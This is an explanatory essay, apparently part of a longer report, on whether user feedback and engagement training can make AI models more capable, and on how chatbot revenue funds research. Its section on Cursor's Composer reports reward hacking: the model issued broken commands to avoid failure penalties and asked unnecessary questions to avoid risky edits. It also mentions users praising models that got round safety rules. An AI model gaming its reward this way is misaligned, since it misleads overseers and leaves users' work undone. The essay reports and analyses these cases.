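Reinforcement learning, like lighter kinds of post-training, may only draw out abilities that a model gained in pretraining. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training might turn that occasional success into a regular one. This would explain why pretraining matters so much. Pachocki (2026) similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

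*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models at different points in their pretraining. Models that more often found the right answer within a set number of attempts before reinforcement learning did better after it. Whether reinforcement learning added new abilities or only sharpened old ones depended on the rest of the training process. In either case, the reward has to identify rare successes, which users' ratings often can't do.

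In the same experiments, training a model to imitate worked solutions lowered its scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Meta's social chatbot learned largely by imitating selected replies, so some of its early losses may have come from imitation rather than from the goal of engagement.

### Why did pretraining speed up in 2026?

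Pretraining has improved since 2022, and about seven times as fast since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures to track the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 47%, began producing what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

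OpenAI has not said in detail what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the rapid progress is partly OpenAI catching up, and it may not last.

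The measurement also has problems. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models may look better partly because they train on more code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because the choice of text made little difference for open models. Capability indices don't show the same sudden break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. METR tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer.

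Models are pretrained to predict text, and the objective doesn't measure whether users return. But popularity did once help decide which text a model saw. Patel and Han (2026) recall in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, contained only web pages that had been linked on Reddit with enough upvotes. OpenAI's GPT-2 trained mostly on data of this kind. The upvotes were a useful user signal because they identified pages that somebody thought worth reading.

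Developers first filtered training data by upvotes, which measure popularity, then switched to better filters once they could measure capability. Some now train a program to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of data and designs from 2019 to 2025 and measured how much computing power each combination saved. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer datasets are also far larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping upvotes. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models.

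### Agents and the Navier–Stokes proof

Developers now also train models as agents, which use tools and work through a task over many steps. METR measures their progress with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that among recent models the horizon had been doubling about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as METR originally estimated. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

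Agents learn in practice environments, such as a software project with a bug to fix and tests that show whether the fix works. Laboratories buy many of these environments from outside companies. Lambert says researchers privately call much of what they buy "crap", but that the leading laboratories still see a clear return on it. Laboratories disclose little else about their training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says only that Anthropic's reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. OpenAI has previously used thumbs-up ratings alongside other rewards, so user signals may well still play a small part in training its newest models, but no laboratory credits them with the gains in reasoning.

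The most famous result so far owes a lot to computing power used after training. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, puts the effort at 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours, and estimates that a person whose full-time job was thinking would need 4,000 years to get through that many tokens. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, explains that models do better on almost any reasoning test when they think for longer. A single model would eventually take too long, so OpenAI has many models work in parallel, which is less efficient but much faster.

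Gaining capability this way conflicts with what keeps casual users happy. OpenAI stopped automatically switching most of them to reasoning models after hearing that they disliked waiting. A company guided mainly by daily use would have had little reason to test what a model could do when given 88 hours.

Models that are skilled at checkable work can also help to make better models. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its progress, which it defines as doubling the fastest pace sustained earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already passed it. If so, a model that is good at programming and experiments helps to build its successor, which a model that is only pleasant to talk to can't do.

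### Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over?

The evidence so far favours training on answers that a program can check, but general intelligence also includes work that no program can check, such as advising a friend, editing a novel or deciding which research question is worth a year of work. If training on checkable tasks doesn't improve these skills, developers will also need some form of human judgement to reach general intelligence.

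The researchers closest to the work are divided on how well models generalise beyond the tasks they are trained on, and some see arguments on both sides. When Patel asked Beren Millidge what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge described models that become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, while a persistent gap remains between those tasks and the real world. But Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. Pachocki accepts that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus but has chosen other priorities. If the Navier–Stokes solution came from a model that OpenAI had not specially prepared for such research, that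 is some evidence of generalisation, though mathematics is also among the easiest subjects to check.

One of Epoch AI's four metrics gives the sceptics some support. The other three accelerated, but scores on WeirdML V2, a coding test, kept improving at a steady pace. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that explanation is right, some of the gains don't carry over fully even from one kind of programming to another. However, this is only one test, and models still improved on it.

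The laboratories seem to be broadening what they reward. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, has a chapter titled "from verifiable rewards to messy user utility". This is a partial concession to optimists about user feedback, since verifiable rewards alone evidently don't cover everything OpenAI wants. But usefulness differs from engagement, and expert ratings or realistic work tasks can cover what verifiable rewards miss without rewarding a model for prolonging the conversation.

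### The experiment nobody has run

Checked answers may have won partly because laboratories gave them most of the effort. If a company had spent five years and billions of dollars on training models to reason for the sake of engagement, the record might look different. To find out, someone would have to start with several copies of one pretrained model and change only the reward:

- One copy earns its reward for correct results.
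- One earns it for the predicted chance that the user comes back.
- One earns it for both, in equal parts.
- One gets no further reinforcement learning, as a control.

Everything else would have to match, including the algorithm, the number of attempts, the time allowed for thinking and the tasks. If one copy practised on competition problems and the other on small talk, any difference could come from the subject matter. A fair test would use real users' requests that have checkable answers, such as the tax question. The first copy would be rewarded for writing $2,792 and the second for whatever made the user likely to return.

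The engagement copy would also need fresh feedback throughout. Otherwise it might fail because its reward model was out of date, a problem that a live product could fix. Researchers would then test all the copies on things none had practised, such as unfamiliar puzzles, long programming tasks and essays that experts judge without knowing which copy wrote them.

The run would have to be long, because a short one would mostly measure flattery. Critics expect the engagement copy to reason about as well as the control however long it trains. Defenders of the perfect engagement maximiser should expect its reasoning to start improving once users tire of compliments and only better answers bring them back. Such an improvement would be the first good evidence that engagement can teach a model to reason. If the third copy beat the first, that would suggest that engagement adds something useful even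 when it can't teach reasoning on its own.

Only a few companies have both the users and the computing power to do this, and they would have to release a model trained to hold people's attention to a large number of users. Meta could already do something much easier, which is to run reasoning tests on the three versions of its assistant that Han and colleagues trained with different weights on heart reactions. The tests would take very little time, but because the training was so short, they could only show whether training on hearts did any damage, not whether years of it would have made the model more intelligent.

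## Can feedback from users make a model more capable?

Feedback from users can make a model better at the work they bring to it. The clearest examples come from programming, where a product can often record whether the work succeeded. There is much less evidence that user feedback improves reasoning or knowledge in general. In studies that trained models on ordinary conversations, the models mostly got better at following instructions and were preferred more often in comparisons. The one large gain in reasoning came from simulated users that pointed out mistakes human annotators had already found.

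### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for this kind of learning. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that a system can't get far beyond people if it learns only by imitating them and pleasing raters. An expert rater picks the better of two answers before anyone has acted on either, so the system never discovers a strategy that the expert undervalues.

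In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn from the consequences of their actions. They call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the environment rather than from a person's judgement of an action before its effects are known. A health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a tutor based on exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials based on measured strength. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

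People can also be part of the environment. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is different from a chef's opinion of the recipe. In the tax example, a user who prefers the chatty draft is judging it before seeing the consequences, such as the tax software rejecting $2,789, which a user could write back to report.

Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes likes and visits, so their definition doesn't rule out engagement. They mention the argument that a single reward could produce broad intelligence. That argument has the same weakness as the case for the perfect engagement maximiser.

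But the scheme they sketch doesn't reward a chatbot for visits. A user sets a goal, such as learning Spanish, and a neural network turns relevant signals, such as exam results, into a reward. The agent practises using that reward, and the user's satisfaction occasionally adjusts the network, so a small amount of human judgement can guide a lot of practice.

User satisfaction is still the top-level goal in this scheme, so part of the problem remains. If a student is happiest with a tutor who sets easy quizzes, the adjustments could favour easy quizzes over exam results. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct many bad rewards, but accept that this is not guaranteed. Their essay proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments, so the case for it depends on whether anyone can make such a feedback loop work with real users.

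### Did the task succeed, or did the user stay?

A product can record whether a reply did its job. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback after each task, calls this an outcome verdict and gives three examples: a customer confirms that a problem is solved, a later check passes, or a reviewer signs off the work. Most measures of engagement instead record whether the user stayed.

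| Recorded event | What it mainly reports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tax software accepts the figure | The task succeeded | The software may not check every line |
| A customer confirms that a problem is solved | The task succeeded | The problem may come back next week |
| A programmer keeps the AI's edit | The task probably succeeded | The programmer may not have read it closely |
| The user sends another message | The user stayed | The message may be a complaint |
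| The user returns tomorrow | The user stayed | The first answer may have left the job unfinished |

Return visits contain some information about success. Suppose 62% of users who get the right tax figure return the next day, compared with 60% of those who get the wrong one, and a compliment from the chatbot raises either rate by five percentage points. Training on return visits would then reward the compliment two and a half times as strongly as the right figure, whereas training on the tax software's check of the figure would reward only the right figure.

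The same user message can even be a bad sign in one system and a good sign in another. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, treats a dissatisfied follow-up message as a bad sign. Meta trained its social chatbot partly on replies chosen because they were likely to get another message. A user who writes "that's wrong, the software wants $2,792" would lower the previous reply's score in Cursor's system and could raise it in Meta's.

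### How Cursor learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a working feedback loop. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

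Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In the simplified version of the reward that Cursor describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%. The situations and probabilities below are invented.

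| Situation | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward if shown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer is halfway through a common word | 90% | +0.65 | Show it |
| The programmer has just named a new function | 40% | +0.15 | Show it |
| The programmer has opened an empty line | 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |

If an acceptance adds a to the reward and a rejection subtracts b, the threshold for making a suggestion is b / (a + b). Making a and b equal would raise the threshold to 50%. Removing the penalty would lower it to zero, and the model would then do best by making a suggestion every time. Similarly, a chatbot that gets a reward for each further message and no penalty for wasting the user's time never has a reason to stop. Edwin Chen complained about this fault when Claude kept improving his email.

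Cursor's method estimates how a small change to the current model would alter that model's average reward, so data from an older version would bias the estimate. The company therefore releases new versions throughout the day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. In the calculation by Gao and colleagues, this kind of frequent renewal lets a developer train for longer before the true score falls.

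The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. The number of rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

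The change helps people who are trying to concentrate, and choosing when not to interrupt takes some judgement. It is evidence that the new model has better timing and selection, but not that it can write code the old model couldn't. Cursor reports no separate test of coding ability for the change.

Acceptance is also only a rough measure of success. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if they are still thinking about it. A programmer can also accept a line that looks right and find a bug in it an hour later.

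### Cheating on live users

Composer, Cursor's larger model, does more of the work itself, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version only if nothing important has got worse.

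Live sessions are attractive for training because they involve real users and real computers. Cursor mostly trains Composer in simulated coding environments, and users are much harder to simulate than computers. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, training on feedback from these sessions increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and reduced delays by 10.3%. The largest gain was in speed. The other two figures measure something close to success, but they are small, and Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor the margins of error.

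The loop also taught Composer to cheat, in two ways that Cursor describes:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a broken command therefore avoided the penalty for failing, and training made broken commands more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lose points. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, and left alone, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

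The second fault is the opposite of what happened at Meta, where training on heart reactions roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because people who are trying to get something done will notice, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This has some merit, but Cursor caught the drop in editing by watching its own statistics, and it doesn't credit users with finding either trick. Users can see and report a broken command or a pointless question, but they are much less likely to notice and report a security hole.

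Cursor's posts help to promote the editor it sells subscriptions to, and the company chose which results to publish, though it is more candid about failures than most companies are in their announcements. Live feedback is also only part of how Composer improved. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to restore it so that the program's original tests pass. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding, at an average cost of $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Users' reactions may have contributed to that result, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates their effect.

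### What ordinary conversations can teach

Most conversations with a chatbot don't end with a passing test or an accepted edit, but they may still contain corrections. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort the users' messages and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request and included feedback, such as a complaint or a clarification. Only 1.25% were praise.

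Jin and colleagues used those messages to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. When a user was dissatisfied, the model rewrote its reply using the user's comment, and training then made the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. As a control, the same model wrote replies without seeing the comment or the earlier reply. AlpacaEval, like ArenaHard, uses another model to judge the answers. UserEval, the researchers' own test, uses a model to judge how well a reply suits a particular WildChat user.

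| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | UserEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's comment | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the user's comment | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |

On the two standard tests, the method achieved nearly all of its gain without the user's comment. The comment made a clear difference only on UserEval, where scores depend on how well a response suits the individual user. The method also depended heavily on using reward models to filter out bad data. Without the filter, the average gain on the standard tests fell from 17.7 points to 3.3.

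Jin and colleagues also reported gains in reasoning. Average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the gains extended to subjects outside the training data. But the users were simulated, because no public collection of real users discussing hard reasoning problems existed. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and had the simulated user say something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Only someone who can follow the solution can give that feedback. The experiment shows that brief, accurate reports of failure can improve reasoning, but not that ordinary users supply them. It also had no control group of rewrites made without the hint, so it is unclear how much the hint itself contributed.

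Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results from real feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on 20,000 conversations at a time. With WildChat data, rewrites made with the complaint raised one of the models, Vicuna, from 6.09 to 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. Rewrites made without it raised Vicuna only to 6.38. On the harder questions of WildBench, Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints but rose to 28.0 without them.

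Both tests use a model as the judge and mix many kinds of request, so neither isolates reasoning or knowledge. One possible explanation is that complaints teach a model to guess what a user left unsaid, which helps with vague requests but hurts performance when the instructions are detailed and clear.

Praise was an even worse guide. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one of the two collections they studied, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get round a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training a model on praise would reinforce those replies.

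### Is the feedback poor, or the test?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) respond directly to this study in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, where they argue that real feedback is useful and that models are bad at judging the results. They planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a command to delete a website's inactive users, so that it would have deleted every user. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment.

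The comments helped both models. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without a comment and 95.6% with one, while the smaller model fixed 42.7% without and 77.9% with. On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. The results for real conversations are less reliable, because the test was whether the new reply did what the user asked for, which favours a reply from a model that has seen the request. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations.

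The researchers then took the cases where only the reply written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong model to choose the better reply. For real conversations, the judge chose the corrected reply in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. In a separate test on planted errors, the larger model was also worse at judging problems it couldn't fix without help. If these findings hold up, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench all understate what users can teach, because each uses a model as the judge. The findings also suggest the best argument for user feedback, which is that people sometimes know something about the task that neither the chatbot nor an automated judge can work out.

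Nobody trained a model in this study, so it doesn't show whether such corrections add up to lasting ability. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on real conversations, and their method doesn't require a judge. It uses the fact that a model often understands its mistake once the user points it out. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method computes a score for each token of the original reply:

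score = log(probability with the objection in view / original probability)

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 60% without the objection and 5% with it. Its score is then log(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.5. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 80%, its score is about +0.13. Training then makes the comma less likely and "YES" slightly more likely. When the next message is about something else, each token's two probabilities are nearly equal, so training changes almost nothing.

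The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. The table shows the percentage-point change in each score. IFEval measures instruction following, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard (code and mathematics) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
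| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The judge rated the models more highly after training, and they became slightly better at following instructions, but their knowledge hardly changed. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead, it lost 0.6 points on code and mathematics and 0.1 on knowledge. These results suggest that training on chats need not damage a model, but they are weak evidence that it makes a model more intelligent. The method also cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. If a user wrongly insists on $2,789 and the model changes its answer to match, training could move it towards the wrong figure.

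### Learning a job from one verdict per task

Feedback about success is more likely to help with agents, because they finish pieces of work that somebody can accept or reject. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small assistant worked through 2,000 office tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet from company files, or 1,800 AI research tasks. It attempted each task once, then received a score and a comment from another model, which simulated a user and had a hidden marking scheme.

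Feedback on a single attempt doesn't show whether a different approach would have gone better, so the researchers saved a copy of each task and had the assistant try it seven more times in private after the feedback arrived. The original version of the model turned the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scored the new attempts against it. Training then favoured the attempts with higher scores.

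Extra attempts help if the best attempt improves on a single one by more than the maximum loss from scoring errors. Tan and colleagues prove that the attempt with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best attempt, where ε is the largest error in the scores, excluding any error that all the attempts share. Suppose a single attempt has an average quality of 0.4 and the best of seven averages 0.6. If no score is off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, so the chosen attempt averages at least 0.5.

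The score of Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, rose from 21.3 to 41.2 on new research tasks and from 40.2 to 46.8 on new office tasks. Its scores on three outside tests of agents also rose by three to four points. But its average over seven general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning was 52.9 both before and after training on the office tasks.

The assistant got better at one type of job, and its performance on everything else stayed the same. The simulated users were more dependable than real users because they marked against fixed criteria. However, the method still beat the untrained model in a short test where 80% of the feedback was misleading.

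### Finding failures and building tests

A developer can also benefit from its users without rewarding the model for their reactions. When a user reports that their tax software calculated $2,792, the developer can confirm the figure with a tax engine, add the question to a test suite and create similar tasks with other incomes. The user has shown where the model fails, and the tax engine supplies the reward. A mistake that most users share does no harm here, because their opinions don't determine the reward.

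Users also show developers which tasks a model should practise. Real programmers give terse, incomplete instructions, which CursorBench is meant to reproduce. In 张, the report on the September 2026 discussion between Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, Schulman explains that laboratories need large post-training teams because people must decide how a model should behave in countless situations. A busy product is a good way to discover those situations. Schulman also agrees with Patel, the host, that better scores on post-training benchmarks don't always mean users will like the result.

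It is less clear that complaints identify the best training material. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer two sets of requests from scratch, one that had drawn complaints and one chosen at random, then trained Vicuna and Mistral on the answers. On MT-Bench, the complaint set gave Vicuna higher scores than the random set but gave Mistral lower ones. On WildBench, the random set did at least as well for both models. People complain for many reasons, including their own vague instructions, so a developer still has to work out which complaints reveal something the model can't do.

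### What happens after hundreds of updates?

Some researchers think a system that can't learn from use isn't fully general. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both see the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general intelligence. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects the same gap. A chatbot that retained what it learned from each correction would fill part of that gap, even if it got no better at mathematics.

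New learning can overwrite old learning. In the September discussion, O'Neill said that models start to lose their earlier general abilities after hundreds of small updates if those updates train them to imitate good answers or to learn from a teacher model's guidance on their own answers. Reinforcement learning preserves old skills better because it changes a model's parameters much less, but it also adds little new knowledge.

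A company that updates its model every five hours would reach 300 updates in about two months. If each update removed 0.1% of the model's remaining ability in some neglected skill, only about 74% of that ability would be left after 300 updates. Comparing each version with its predecessor helps catch sudden failures, but the change between versions would be too small for ordinary tests to detect. The developer would also need to compare the model with a version from months earlier, on skills that current users rarely ask for.

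The published experiments are more reassuring than O'Neill's account, but they are much shorter or narrower. Tan and colleagues found no general loss after their stream of tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a model three preferences in turn over 1,500 interactions, and it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. Those preferences were compatible, though, and a style preference is easier to retain than the ability to solve differential equations. O'Neill was speaking from experience and gave no figures, so the rate of forgetting in a large commercial model remains uncertain.

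Millidge described the problem as a conflict between a model's ability to change and its stability. He said a base model's improvement eventually levels off if a company keeps training it, which is why laboratories keep training new ones. The small updates to the old model are then lost, but the tasks, tests and corrections that users supplied can help train its replacement. All three expected new models to become more frequent, going from one every three months to one every week, then every day and eventually every hour.

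O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, argue that continual learning gets harder as a model becomes more general. Their company, Baseten, sells model training, so it would benefit from a future with many specialised models. But the argument fits the evidence from Cursor, whose Tab model has one job and a clear signal of whether it succeeded. Cursor loses little if Tab gets worse at French, while a company trying to build general intelligence has to notice and repair every such loss.

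## Does a popular chatbot pay for research on general intelligence or divert it?

A company can spend the money from its users on research, even if it doesn't train on their reactions. ChatGPT has helped OpenAI fund research, partly through subscriptions but probably more by attracting investors. It has also competed with research for computers and attention, and OpenAI's leaders accept that the company fell behind in some areas while ChatGPT was booming. The records of Character.AI and Anthropic suggest that a popular chatbot isn't enough to sustain this kind of research, and that a company can pay for it in other ways.

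According to the funding argument, a chatbot's users bring in revenue and attract investment, the money buys computing power, and researchers use that power to build more capable models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI leads to more revenue, then more computing power, then better AI again. This loop doesn't require the users' data, so it would work just as well if OpenAI earned the money from an unrelated product.

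### How much money do a billion users bring in?

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that ChatGPT had a billion users and that maybe a third of Americans used it every week. OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. For years subscribers offset this cost, and The Information once described ChatGPT subscriptions as the source of virtually all of OpenAI's revenue.

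OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024. AI companies now usually quote annualised revenue, which extends the income from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, and to about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. But the November figure was no higher than it had been two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

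Consumers supply a shrinking share of this money. Business revenue overtook consumer revenue in July 2026, and in November Brockman said businesses accounted for most of OpenAI's sales. If consumers supply less than half of $50 billion, a billion users bring in an average of less than $25 each per year.

Advertising is the revenue source that depends most directly on engagement, because more visits and messages make room for more ads. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, or $3 per user per year. It may not last, because it was measured just after a shopping event.

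More users therefore don't automatically mean more money for research. Suppose it costs $10 a year to serve each of 1,000 users, and those who don't subscribe bring in $3 each from ads. If 50 of them pay $20 a month, the company takes in $14,850 a year and has $4,850 left. If only 20 subscribe, it loses $2,260, and doubling the number of users with the same share subscribing would double the loss.

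### Who pays for the computers?

OpenAI's customers have paid for only part of its research. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI. The last figure assumes that OpenAI spread its projected $9 billion of spending on research computing evenly over 2025.

| | 2024 | August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $1.8 billion | $4 billion |
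| Left for everything else | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |
| Computing for research and development | $5 billion | about $3.8 billion |

If OpenAI had spent all the leftover money on research computing and paid no salaries, its customers would have covered 38% of the research computing in 2024 and roughly half in late 2025. The true shares must be lower because OpenAI pays its staff.

Investors covered most of the difference, and ChatGPT may have helped most by attracting their money. Epoch AI attributes the start of the boom in AI investment to the hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue that language models gained after ChatGPT's launch. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. A free user who costs OpenAI a few dollars a year could still have been worth the expense if a large audience persuaded investors to put in billions.

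That only works while investors expect the business to keep growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its annualised revenue reached that level only in the autumn. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter, although a later article by the same writer puts the loss at $13.5 billion.

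Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but the company reportedly plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. It is also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Several early testers said they disliked GPT-6.2, and one did not recommend it over an Anthropic model for coding. Forlini links OpenAI's flat revenue partly to this poor reception. If that is right, OpenAI's large audience did not prevent a disappointing model from hurting its revenue.

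### How much of the computing goes to research?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models in its products, which puts research and development at 73% of the total. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not use most of OpenAI's computing that year.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other development work. A company therefore needs enough money to work out what the final run should be as well as to carry it out, unless it can copy someone else.

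The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so its figures for the last few months of that year are projections. It also leaves out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. And research and development includes OpenAI's video model, Sora, and GPT-4o's image generator, so the 73% does not measure research on general intelligence.

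Epoch AI gives a projected $9 billion for research and development in 2025. If the 2026 commitment of $50 billion is about triple the 2025 total, that total was around $17 billion, and research received a little over half. Research's share had fallen by about 20 percentage points in a year, but its budget had almost doubled. The smaller share supports the view that ChatGPT diverts resources from research, while the larger budget supports the view that it pays for research. I find the budget more persuasive, because an experiment needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the company's total that is.

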